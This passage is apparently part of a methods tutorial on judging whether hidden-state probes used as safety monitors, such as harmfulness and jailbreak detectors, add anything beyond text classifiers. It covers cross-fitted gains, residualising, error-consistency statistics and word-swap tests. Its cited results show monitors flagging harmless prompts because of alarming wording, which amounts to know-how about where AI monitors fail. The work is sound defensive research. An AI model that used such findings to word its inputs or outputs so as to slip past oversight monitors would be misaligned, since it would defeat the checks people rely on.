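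Subtraction gives zero in every row. The best accuracy with both classifiers is also the same in every row, because when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. So a researcher who measured the gain in accuracy would conclude that the probe is redundant in all three cases. AUROC would show the difference here, rising from 0.90 to 0.97 if the errors are independent. A developer could also use this gain by having a monitor act automatically on the 82% of prompts where the classifiers agree and send the rest to a person.

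### A procedure for safety probes

For a harmfulness probe, a researcher can use the text classifier's score as B and proceed as follows:

1. Set aside a test set and divide the remaining prompts into, say, five parts, keeping paraphrases of the same prompt together.
2. Train the text classifier on four parts and score the fifth, and repeat this until every training prompt has a score from a classifier that did not train on it. Do the same with the probe.
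3. Fit one logistic regression that predicts the label from these text scores, and another that predicts it from the text scores and the probe scores.
4. Train the text classifier and the probe on all the training prompts, score the test prompts, and compute the gain, which is the average of log₂ p(label given both scores) − log₂ p(label given text score).
5. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test prompts, with replacement, and recompute the gain. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is a bootstrap interval for the gain.
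6. Divide the test prompts into bands with similar text scores and check whether the probe separates harmful from harmless prompts within each band.

Researchers call the scores in step 2 out-of-fold or cross-fitted scores. They are necessary because a classifier does much better on its own training prompts than on new ones. With 400 training prompts and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can nearly always fit every label, even random ones. Using its scores on these prompts would make even a worthless probe seem to have a large gain. In-sample text scores usually cause the opposite error, because a text classifier with thousands of n-grams may also fit its training prompts almost perfectly and seem to leave the probe nothing to add.

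Step 6 guards against errors from the logistic regressions' assumption that the log-odds of "harmful" are a weighted sum of the scores. If the text score is related to the label in a more complicated way, the probe score may improve the predictions only by correcting this misfit. A comparison within bands doesn't rely on the assumption, as long as the bands are narrow enough. The previous section's example with 1,000 prompts has two bands, prompts with "kill" and prompts without it. The probe that reads the word gives every prompt in a band the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5 and its gain is zero. The probe that reads the concept is right on 95% of the prompts in each band, and its gain is about 0.17 bits.

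Adding the probe's score in step 3 measures what this particular probe contributes. The researcher could add the whole hidden state instead, but it may contain information that the probe doesn't use, so a gain from the hidden state would not show that the probe adds anything to the text classifier.

Adding the hidden state can also leave the probe making almost no use of the baseline's features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) combined 24,576 numbers from the hidden states with a handful of surface features in a single probe. The surface features kept only 0.011% of the weight in one part of the data, and the combined probe scored about the same as one without them. Such a probe does not effectively condition on the baseline. To address this, the paper compressed the hidden states before adding the surface features.

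### The procedure in practice

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used nearly the same procedure in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* but measured the gain in AUROC. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to give the catalogue identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. They also gave both models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

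Li, Ma and Wang's baseline combined five groups of features, which covered the answer itself, its form, its text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They trained a separate classifier on each group and combined the out-of-fold scores with a logistic regression. They then added a hidden-state score as one more input. For the bootstrap, they resampled each prompt with all its answers, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

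On the identifier task, the hidden states added 0.0016 to the AUROC for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama, and on the multiple-choice questions they added 0.0289 and 0.0596. All four intervals were above zero. On their own, the hidden states did better on the identifier task, where they added less. For Qwen, a classifier using only the identifier the model had given reached 0.9826, so even a perfect detector could have added at most 0.0174.

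*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison for a probe on a model with 4 billion parameters. The probe's AUROC was 0.0353 higher than that of a text baseline, and adding the probe's score to that baseline raised its AUROC by 0.0369. The combined classifier's AUROC was therefore only 0.0016 higher than the probe's alone. The two comparisons give almost the same result here because the text baseline added very little to the probe's predictions.

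### How the choice of text classifier changes the gain

A conditional gain depends on the baseline it is measured against. The text baseline in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, and had an AUROC of 0.7783. Logistic regression on the same features reached 0.7548. Against this weaker classifier, the probe's lead would have been 0.0588 instead of 0.0353, with the same probe and text features.

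The amount of training data can make as large a difference. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports that a TF-IDF classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 after training on 500 labelled texts and 0.904 after training on about 5,082. A researcher who compares a probe with the version trained on 500 texts may credit the hidden states with a gain that more labels would also have given the text classifier. Tsatsos reduced the risk of a weak baseline by trying four kinds of text input, including single words, word pairs and the length of the prompt. The best classifier used sequences of three to five characters, which let it recognise parts of words that it never saw whole in training.

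A stronger baseline also reduced the gain in the study by Li, Ma and Wang. In their main analysis of Llama's multiple-choice answers, the text features covered only the option the model chose. When the features also covered the model's full response, the gain from the hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (95% confidence interval 0.0264 to 0.0515).

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a case of parity in predicting early on whether a model would answer a question correctly. Token probabilities and features of the question together reached an AUROC of 0.681, and hidden states alone reached 0.683. Adding hidden states from the first 48 tokens still raised the AUROC by 0.049 over a baseline that also included the last hidden state of the prompt (interval 0.008 to 0.089).

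But a TF-IDF classifier had access to the same 48 tokens. Once both baselines accounted for question difficulty, the hidden states' advantage over this classifier was only 0.014, with an interval that included zero (−0.023 to 0.050). So the gain over token probabilities and question features was real, but much of it may have come from words that the baseline had not included.

### Removing the cue from the hidden states

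Some researchers instead try to remove the cues from the hidden states, a method called residualising, and test whether a probe still works. They fit a regression that predicts each hidden state from measured cues, subtract the prediction, and train a new probe on what remains.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, did this for probes that seemed to recognise three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelled each question by its benchmark: deductive for LogiQA, inductive for ARC, and abductive for αNLI, which asks for the best explanation of two observations. A linear probe at layer 32 was 100% accurate. They then removed everything that a linear regression could predict from the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell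 to about 33.5%, which is practically chance.

They conclude that the separation was "entirely driven by format confounds". Their test could hardly have come out differently, because each of the three benchmarks has its own label. For example, every LogiQA question is labelled deductive, and no other question is. A regression on the source therefore predicts the average hidden state for each source, which is also the average for each label. Subtracting these predictions leaves all three classes with practically the same average.

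A linear probe can't separate classes that have the same average. If every deductive question scored above some cut-off and every other question below it, the average scores would differ. The method would therefore also reduce a perfect detector of deductive reasoning to chance. In terms of conditional probing, the source determines the label, so a baseline that includes it leaves no uncertainty for the hidden state to reduce.

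Sahoo and colleagues state that source and label correspond perfectly, and they acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave this to future work. Their other results don't establish what the probe uses either. A classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, but it could have scored about two thirds by identifying every αNLI question, since only αNLI has two options, and guessing between the other two benchmarks. When they restricted the data to LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe's accuracy was still nearly perfect. Sahoo and colleagues may well be right about what the probe uses, because the benchmarks differ so much in topic and style, but residualising on the source can't show that they are.

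The method is more informative when cue and label overlap only partly. Take the 1,000 prompts again, where "kill" occurs in 475 of the 500 harmful prompts and 25 of the 500 harmless ones, and suppose that one number in the hidden state is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Its average is +0.9 for prompts with the word and −0.9 for prompts without it. After subtraction, four values remain:

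| Prompt | Before | After removing the word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with "kill" | +1 | +0.1 |
| Harmful, without "kill" | +1 | +1.9 |
| Harmless, with "kill" | −1 | −1.9 |
| Harmless, without "kill" | −1 | −0.1 |

The sign still gives the right label for every prompt, whereas a number that only recorded the word would now be zero everywhere. But a little noise in the hidden states would make the values of ±0.1 unreliable, and the result would then depend mostly on the 50 prompts where the word and the label disagree.

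### Word counts and language models as partners for a probe

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues compared probes with word counts and combined probes with other monitors. They trained their classifiers on about 8,000 synthetic texts from GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets from other sources, such as medical reports and red-teaming prompts. Their main probe, an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B, had a mean AUROC of about 0.92. It learns how much weight to give each token's hidden state before adding them up.

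The best word-count classifier, an SVM on TF-IDF features, did far worse. When one classifier is much better than another, conditioning is hardly needed, since the gain from adding the better one must be at least as large as its lead. But the lead here is partly a result of the data. McKenzie and colleagues had removed training texts that relied heavily on telltale words such as "emergency" and "trivial", which left the word-count classifier less to learn from. The test datasets also had very different vocabularies from the training data, so the comparison measures both what each classifier learned and how well it handles new words.

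McKenzie and colleagues combined the probe with language models rather than word counts. They ran the probe on every text, sent those with scores closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. Many of these combinations did better than either monitor alone. Even adding a fine-tuned Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters improved the results, although that model alone did worse than the probe. Adding the probe to the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did not improve its score, but the combination reached a similar score with less compute.

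One combination, the probe with a prompted rather than fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, did much worse than the probe alone. A fixed average gives each score a weight of one half, even if one of them is unhelpful. This could not happen with conditional probing if there were enough training data, because a fitted classifier can give an unhelpful score a weight of zero.

McKenzie and colleagues take the improvements as a sign that the probe and the language models capture complementary information. This is plausible, but combining two noisy measurements of the same thing also improves the result, just as the average of two thermometers is usually more accurate than either one.

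### A gain from the same cue

A probe can therefore improve on a text classifier even if both respond only to a surface cue. Suppose that the cue is how alarming the vocabulary of a prompt is, that it varies between prompts with a variance of 1, and that it alone determines what the classifiers have to predict. The text classifier measures the cue with random noise that has a variance of 1, and the probe measures it with independent noise that has a variance of 0.25. The text score then explains

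1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50

of the variance in the cue. Both scores together explain

1 − 1 / (1 + 1/1 + 1/0.25) = 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

The gain of 0.33 is large, but the probe knows nothing about harmfulness. It only measures the vocabulary more precisely.

This could easily happen. A word-count classifier can learn that "kill" is alarming, but it can't learn the same about "slay" unless that word also occurs in its training prompts. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text that the two words are related, and its hidden states may represent them similarly. A probe that responds to violent vocabulary would then recognise prompts that the word-count classifier misses, and would still flag the question about the Python process. The attention probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* did much better than word counts, yet it flagged a harmless question about collecting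 a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

Statisticians call the general problem residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as expected, since ice cream doesn't cause the deaths. Controlling instead for people's simulated ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33. Only 40% of the variation in these ratings reflected the actual temperature, so controlling for them removed only part of its influence. Such a spurious correlation appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

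Like the heat ratings, a text classifier's score measures the surface cues imperfectly, so any cues it misses can be mistakenly credited to the probe.

A larger dataset makes this problem worse. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard test at the 5% level would wrongly find a separate contribution when the control variable is imperfect. In one setting with 300 observations and a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the error rate was 9%. In another with 30,000 observations and weaker correlations, it was 25%, and with a reliability of 0.4 it was 76%. More data make the estimate more precise, but they don't remove the bias. Similarly, a bootstrap interval that excludes zero shows that the probe improves on this text classifier, but it doesn't show that the probe uses anything other than surface cues.

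Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that account for the unreliability of each measure. That is difficult for surface cues, because nobody has a complete list of them or knows how reliably a classifier measures each one. A more practical check is to improve the text classifier step by step and see whether the gain from adding the probe shrinks. Hewitt and colleagues' baseline, which uses word vectors from the model's own input layer, could help. Related words have similar vectors, so a classifier based on them can generalise from "kill" to "slay" without using context.

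This strategy can fail when the text classifier is as strong as a fine-tuned language model, because such a classifier may detect harmfulness rather than a shortcut. The probe may then add nothing to the text classifier's predictions because both detect harmfulness.

### Reasons for a zero gain

A gain near zero shows that the probe's score adds little to the text score for predicting the labels on this test set. It doesn't show that the probe uses the same cues as the text classifier, since even a perfect detector of harmfulness would have a gain of zero if the text classifier could already predict every label from the presence of one word.

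When the words reveal most but not all of the labels, the amount a probe can add depends on the text classifier's accuracy. A yes-or-no classifier that errs equally often in both classes leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty at 84% accuracy, 0.29 bits at 95% and only 0.08 bits at 99%. Naive Bayes scored between 0.84 and 1.00 in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, so the largest possible gain would have differed greatly between combinations of datasets. A gain of 0.05 bits would be minor at 84% accuracy but would remove more than half of the remaining uncertainty at 99%.

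There may also be too little data to detect a gain, and the interval around the estimated gain shows whether this is likely. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (2026), a study that predicts depressive symptoms from childhood essays, added a TF-IDF score for the essays to a baseline of six background variables. The AUC changed by −0.0012, with a 95% interval from −0.0034 to 0.0011, so any improvement must be very small. The interval for the looped language models, from −0.023 to 0.050, also includes zero, but it includes a gain as large as the one the hidden states had shown over the weaker baseline.

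In the example of two classifiers with independent errors, the gain of 0.21 bits would have a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.32 with 200 test prompts, and from about 0.16 to 0.26 with 1,000. About 85% of the gain comes from the prompts that the text classifier gets wrong, and at 90% accuracy it gets only about 20 of 200 wrong.

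## Comparing errors example by example

A conditional gain is one number for a whole test set. To find out where a probe and a text classifier differ, a researcher can also compare their answers prompt by prompt. This requires only the labels and both lists of predictions for the same test set. Each prompt then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Text classifier right | Text classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
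| Probe right | *a* | *b* |
| Probe wrong | *c* | *d* |

### Gains and losses

The probe is right on *a* + *b* prompts and the text classifier on *a* + *c*. With *n* prompts in total, the difference in accuracy is

(*a* + *b*)/*n* − (*a* + *c*)/*n* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

Prompts that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) calls *b*/*n* the gains and *c*/*n* the losses, so the difference in accuracy is gains minus losses. Parity means only that the two are equal. If a probe and a text classifier are each right on 900 of 1,000 prompts, *b* and *c* could both be 0 or both be 100, so the classifiers could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 200 prompts.

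A gap in accuracy can also hide losses, as the NLI results of Gururangan and colleagues show. DIIN, the best of their full-input models, scored 86.5% on SNLI, compared with 67.0% for fastText, a much simpler classifier that didn't see the premises. DIIN's scores on the easy and hard parts imply that it was right and fastText wrong on 24.0% of all examples, and that the reverse was true on 4.4%.

The table depends on the threshold chosen for each classifier. If two classifiers have the same AUROC, the researcher still has to choose these thresholds before counting errors, for example by allowing both the same false alarm rate.

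### Residual accuracy, McNemar's test and error consistency

Residual accuracy is the probe's accuracy on the prompts that the text classifier gets wrong:

residual accuracy = *b* / (*b* + *d*).

Residual accuracy is 0 if the probe repeats all of the text classifier's errors and 1 if it repeats none. If the errors are unrelated, it is about equal to the probe's overall accuracy. The scores on the "hard" part of SNLI are residual accuracies, although Gururangan and colleagues did not use the term. Residual accuracy leaves out the losses, so Xu and Gao report gains and losses alongside it.

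McNemar's test is for finding out whether two classifiers are equally accurate. Its statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the classifiers are equally accurate in the long run, *b* and *c* differ only by chance, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples. The test does not measure whether the classifiers make the same errors. The statistic is 0 both when *b* = *c* = 10 and when *b* = *c* = 100.

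A statistic of 0 does not prove equal accuracy either, because the estimated accuracy difference is less certain when the two classifiers disagree more often. When *b* and *c* are similar, its standard error is about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. On 1,000 prompts, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points when *b* = *c* = 10 and about 2.8 points when *b* = *c* = 100.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for the overlap itself, which they call error consistency. They wanted to know whether people and image-recognition networks make errors on the same pictures. Two classifiers with accuracies *p* and *q* and unrelated errors are both right or both wrong on a share of examples equal to

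expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The observed share is (*a* + *d*)/*n*. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each answer is correct:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the two classifiers make exactly the same errors, 0 if they share as many errors as chance would produce, and negative if they share fewer.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a concrete meaning for classifiers with equal accuracy. Imagine that one classifier copies the other's result on some randomly chosen examples, and is independently right or wrong on the rest with the same overall accuracy. Kappa then equals the share of copied results. On the prompts that the text classifier gets wrong, the probe can be right only where it does not copy, so at parity

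residual accuracy = *p* × (1 − κ).

Anyone who knows the shared accuracy can therefore calculate kappa from the residual accuracy, and vice versa. McNemar's statistic is always 0 at parity, so it adds no information.

### Ties on agent failures

Xu and Gao apply these ideas to systems that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step where it went wrong. One of their benchmarks, AFTraj, has a test set of 163 failures. A system reads each log turn by turn, and its answer is the turn it names when it first raises an alarm. Xu and Gao trained a TF-IDF classifier that scores each turn by its words alone. They also prompted GPT-4.1, a language model, which could read all the turns so far. The classifier and GPT-4.1 each gave the correct answer on 82 failures.

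Xu and Gao used GPT-4.1's answers rather than its internal states, so it is a judge here, not a probe. The TF-IDF classifier is a partial-input baseline because it cannot compare a turn with earlier ones. The arithmetic of their tie is the same as it would be for a tie between a probe and a text classifier.

Two further comparisons come from agents that work with videos, DVD and EVA. The baseline there ignores the log and always names the last step. These are the results for all three, with kappa and McNemar's statistic calculated from the counts:

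| | AFTraj | DVD | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | TF-IDF on one turn | Last step | Last step |
| Both right | 36 | 84 | 399 |
| Only GPT-4.1 right | 46 | 27 | 2 |
| Only baseline right | 46 | 39 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 35 | 18 | 346 |
| GPT-4.1's lead, in points | 0.0 | −7.1 | 0.1 |
| Residual accuracy of GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 60.0% | 0.6% |
| McNemar's statistic | 0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Kappa | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

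GPT-4.1 and the TF-IDF classifier both scored 50.3% on AFTraj, but they disagreed about more than half of the failures. If their errors were unrelated, both would have been right on about 41 failures, and both were right on 36. An approximate 95% interval for kappa runs from −0.28 to 0.02, so their errors may well be unrelated, but they are not largely the same. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that GPT-4.1 also relies on the words of a single turn.

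The tie also depends on the mix of failures. In 108 of the runs, the failure came from an error injected for the benchmark, and in the other 55 the agent failed on its own. The TF-IDF classifier was right on 71 of the injected failures and 11 of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 52 and 30. Each was ahead by 19 on one type, so they would not have tied on a test set with a different mix.

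On EVA, GPT-4.1's accuracy was almost as close to the baseline's as on AFTraj, but the two made nearly identical mistakes. GPT-4.1 named the last step in 744 of 748 runs and found only 2 of the 348 errors that had occurred one step earlier. Accuracy differences alone would not show that GPT-4.1 behaved like the baseline on EVA but not on AFTraj.

The DVD result shows why residual accuracy can mislead by itself. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the baseline missed (60%), but it also missed 39 errors that the baseline found, so its overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower. With a McNemar statistic of 2.2, that gap could be due to chance.

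These tasks have many possible answers, so two systems can both be wrong but give different answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency counts this as agreement. For example, GPT-4.1 and the TF-IDF classifier may have named different turns on the 35 AFTraj failures that both got wrong. This can't happen when there are only two possible labels, because two classifiers that both mislabel a harmless prompt must both have answered "harmful".

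### A probe on the same failures

Xu and Gao also trained a linear probe on AFTraj. After each turn, the probe took as input Qwen3-8B's layer 16 hidden state at the last token of the log so far. It was right on 101 of the 163 failures, 19 more than the TF-IDF classifier. They report the probe's totals by domain and type of failure, but they don't cross-tabulate its successes and errors with those of the TF-IDF classifier.

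The totals still limit the possible values in this table. The probe's gains must exceed its losses by 19, so it found at least 19 of the 81 failures that the TF-IDF classifier missed. The totals for each combination of domain and type show that it found at most 50. The probe's residual accuracy is therefore between 23% and 62%.

For coding tasks, the range is much narrower. The TF-IDF classifier missed 13 of 37 failures and the probe missed 2, so the probe must have found at least 11 of the 13.

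On the mathematics tasks, the probe and the TF-IDF classifier each classified 39 of 58 failures correctly. Both missed all nine natural failures, and each made ten errors on the 49 injected ones. The totals don't show how many of those ten errors the two shared, so kappa on the injected failures could be anywhere from −0.26, if they shared none, to 1, if they shared all ten.

If the two classifiers each made ten errors on the other 49 failures and shared none of them, kappa would be −0.26 on those 49 but 0.22 on all 58, because the nine natural failures that both missed count as agreement. A positive kappa may therefore come from a group of examples that both classifiers tend to get wrong, even if they share no errors on the rest.

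### When both classifiers are almost always right

Harmfulness probes and their text baselines often score above 95%. Suppose that each makes 50 errors on 1,000 prompts. If the errors are unrelated, chance leads us to expect 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 shared errors. Compare a pair that shares 40 errors with a pair that shares 3:

| | 40 shared errors | 3 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 940 | 903 |
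| Only probe right | 10 | 47 |
| Only text classifier right | 10 | 47 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 3 |
| Same answer | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| McNemar's statistic | 0 | 0 |
| Residual accuracy of the probe | 20% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Both pairs are at parity. The pair with three shared errors agrees on 90.6% of the prompts, almost exactly the 90.5% that unrelated errors would produce. A researcher who reports that a probe and a text classifier agree on nine prompts in ten has therefore not shown that they have anything in common beyond high accuracy.

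Near the ceiling, even small differences in accuracy imply a lot about the errors. Suppose that the text classifier is 95% accurate and the probe 99%. On 1,000 prompts, the text classifier makes 50 errors and the probe makes 10. The probe can repeat at most 10 of the text classifier's 50 errors, so it corrects at least 40 of them, or four fifths. In general,

residual accuracy ≥ 1 − (probe's error rate / text classifier's error rate).

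When the text classifier scores 95% and the probe scores 99%, the probe correctly classifies most of the examples the text classifier gets wrong. A critic who calls these scores "comparable" overlooks this. The probe may be detecting harmfulness, or it may be using the same cues more reliably.

Kappa is hard to interpret in this case. If all 10 of the probe's errors are among the text classifier's 50, the overlap is as large as it can be, but kappa is only 0.32. Geirhos and colleagues derive the general limits on kappa, and Klein and colleagues warn that it cannot be high when accuracies differ substantially. Kappa is 0 if only one classifier makes errors and undefined if neither does.

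Small test sets make all these measures unreliable. On a test set of 200 prompts in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a text classifier with 95% accuracy would make ten errors and a probe with 98% accuracy would make four. The probe would therefore be right on at least six of the ten prompts the text classifier got wrong. If it were right on exactly six, its residual accuracy would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%.

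Whether the probe is significantly better than the text classifier can also depend on which prompts each one gets wrong, even if their accuracies stay the same. If the probe's four errors are all among the text classifier's ten, an exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03. If none of them are, the p-value is 0.18. For two classifiers with ten errors each, each additional shared error raises kappa by about 0.11.

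Klein and colleagues recommend calculating a bootstrap interval for kappa, keeping both classifiers' results for each example together when resampling. In their simulations, 95% intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 examples, and they were especially wide when the classifiers were close to perfect. They advise using at least 1,000 examples on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%.

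The in-distribution tests by Wang and colleagues meet neither condition, because they have at most 200 prompts and the probes are more than 98% accurate. Anyone with the predictions could fill in the table of successes and errors, but it would often contain few errors. Adding harder prompts would help more than adding prompts of the same kind.

Xu and Gao found an extreme case in another benchmark, which uses logs from a text-game agent called ALFAgent. A TF-IDF classifier that read one step at a time found the faulty step in all 311 runs. Because it made no errors, they could not calculate a residual accuracy. They instead moved a cue and checked whether the judges' answers changed.

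### Shared errors without a shared cue

Even a large overlap has explanations other than a shared cue, the simplest being wrong labels. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and the probe and the text classifier both judge these 40 prompts correctly. Each also makes mistakes on ten other prompts, with none in common. The researcher would count 50 errors for each, 40 of them shared, and calculate a kappa of 0.79. Even a flawless detector of harmfulness would have a residual accuracy of only 20% against this text classifier, because it too would disagree with the 40 wrong labels.

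Some examples are also harder than others for almost any classifier. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained 13 versions of an image-recognition network, changing for example its architecture, its random starting weights or the order of the training images. Kappa was about 0.7 whatever they changed, even when they trained the networks on non-overlapping sets of images. All 13 networks got the same 48.2% of the test images right and the same 14.3% wrong, so they differed in whether they were right on only the remaining 37.5%.

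Meding and colleagues then removed the very easy and very hard images. Kappa fell sharply and in many cases approached zero. Part of this drop was unavoidable, since they had removed only images on which the networks agreed. But their result shows that a kappa of 0.7 may depend more on the test images than on how similar two classifiers are.

Harmfulness data could behave the same way. For example, a request might reveal its harmful purpose only in its last clause. A word-count classifier may miss it because it contains few alarming words, and a probe may miss it because the model represents its purpose weakly. Both would then make the same error for different reasons.

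Errors may also cluster in one class. If each classifier makes all 50 of its errors on the 500 harmful prompts, chance alone produces five shared errors on average instead of 2.5. Separate tables for harmful and harmless prompts prevent the researcher from mistaking this extra overlap for evidence of a common cue.

When the baseline is a language model, similar training may add to the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more when wrong. Goel and colleagues, using a measure that corrects for accuracy, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

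Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy. They give the example of two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but always produce the same output.

### Separate errors from the same cue

Two classifiers that rely on the same cue can have a kappa near zero if they detect it imperfectly, so Geirhos and colleagues' claim that a kappa of zero implies two different strategies is too strong. Suppose that a probe and a text classifier both respond only to violent vocabulary, and that each fails to detect it correctly on 50 of 1,000 prompts, for unrelated reasons. They would then share about two or three errors, and kappa would be close to zero.

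The probe's residual accuracy would be about 95%. A low kappa therefore shows that the probe does not reproduce the text classifier's decisions. Like a conditional gain, it does not show whether the probe relies on surface cues.

Thresholds can also create disagreements that mean very little. Goel and colleagues describe two models that assign probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to the same answer. The models are practically identical but count as disagreeing because they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, while models that assign 0.99 and 0.51 count as agreeing. Their measure uses the probabilities instead of the final answers. It would need some care with Naive Bayes because the independence assumption often pushes probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

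### Reference pairs

Many things affect kappa, so a value for a probe and a text classifier means little without other values to compare it with. Geirhos and colleagues made such comparisons for CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, its kappa with people averaged 0.066. Pairs of people averaged 0.331 with each other, so randomness in people's errors doesn't fully explain the low value. CORnet-S had a kappa of 0.711 with an ordinary network, which shows that its errors were much more like that network's than like a person's.

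For a harmfulness probe, a researcher could randomly divide the training prompts into halves A and B, train a text classifier and a probe on each half, and run all four on the same test prompts. This gives three kinds of pairs with no training prompts in common:

- The two text classifiers show how much overlap to expect from the same method with different training data.
- The two probes show the same for probes.
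- The probe from half A with the text classifier from half B, and the reverse, show how similar the errors are across the two methods.

Suppose kappa is 0.6 for the two text classifiers, 0.6 for the two probes and 0.2 for the mixed pairs, with similar accuracies. The errors of the probe and the text classifier then differ by more than a change of training data can explain. If all three values are 0.6, the probe's errors resemble a text classifier's as closely as another text classifier's errors do. That would make a shared cue more plausible, but wrong labels and hard prompts could also raise all three values to the same level.

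*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, using the rank correlation between scores rather than kappa. Although all the detectors were trained on the same distribution of data, the scores of a probe and a small external classifier (a separate model) were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the small external classifier also lowered the success rate of attacks much more than combining the two external classifiers did.

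The paper infers that the probe uses complementary signals. The comparison with a reference pair supports this inference better than a single low correlation would, but noisier scores would also lower the correlation.

A researcher who finds more shared errors than the reference pairs would suggest can also read them, which takes less than an hour for forty prompts. If most of the prompts have wrong labels, the overlap is weak evidence about either classifier. If many are harmless questions with words such as "kill", and both classifiers flagged them, a shared cue is a likely explanation. The researcher can test it by changing those words and running the probe again.

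## Changing the cue while holding the concept fixed

To find out whether a probe depends on the word "kill", a researcher needs prompts in which the word and the harm point in different directions. Such prompts either contain the word and are harmless, or lack the word and are harmful. They are rare in most datasets, so the researcher usually has to write them or edit existing ones:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
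|---|---|---|
| With "kill" | "How can I kill a person?" | "How can I kill a Python process?" |
| Without "kill" | "How can I poison my neighbour?" | "How can I stop a Python process?" |

Moving down a column changes the cue and keeps the concept fixed, and moving along a row does the opposite. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises worked along a row, because the correct label changed while the hypothesis kept all its cues. With enough prompts in each cell, the researcher can calculate two effects:

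cue effect = share flagged with the cue − share flagged without it, among prompts with the same label,

concept effect = share of harmful prompts flagged − share of harmless prompts flagged, among prompts with the same cue.

A perfect detector of harmfulness has a cue effect of zero and a concept effect of 100 percentage points. These values are reversed for a probe that uses only the word, and a probe that uses both the word and harmfulness has values in between.

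### Harmless prompts in malicious wording

In their second study, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to replace the dangerous terms in malicious prompts with harmless ones that look or sound similar, and to leave the grammar and length unchanged. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original malicious prompts and on benign ones from Alpaca or Dolly were at least 98.6% accurate on the original data but only 8.0% to 37.0% accurate on the cleaned prompts.

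The cleaned prompts are benign, so an accuracy of 8.0% means that the probe still flagged 92% of them. This is easy to misread because, according to one of the paper's captions, the probes "maintain high accuracy on cleaned malicious content". That fits the numbers only if "malicious" is the right answer in the caption. If the 8.0% were scored that way too, it would mean that the probe had stopped flagging nearly all the cleaned prompts, as a good detector should. The next experiment rules this out, because its scoring treats "benign" as the correct label.

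For that experiment, GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, changing the sentence patterns but not the harmless content. Accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. These are the shares of prompts that the probes flagged, for the probes trained with Alpaca:

| | Harmful content | Harmless content |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | nearly all | 63.5% to 79.4% |
| Paraphrased wording | no results | 0% to 17.3% |

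The probes flagged harmless prompts more often when they had the original wording, by 58 to 77 percentage points depending on the model and dataset. When the original wording was kept, replacing the harmful content lowered the share flagged by only about 20 to 35 points. The probes therefore responded more to the wording than to the content, which is direct evidence of a shortcut. A comparison of scores on the original test set could not have provided this evidence. The choice of an SVM doesn't explain the result, because logistic regression and a small neural network trained on Gemma's hidden states also got only about 23% to 30% of the prompts with replaced content right.

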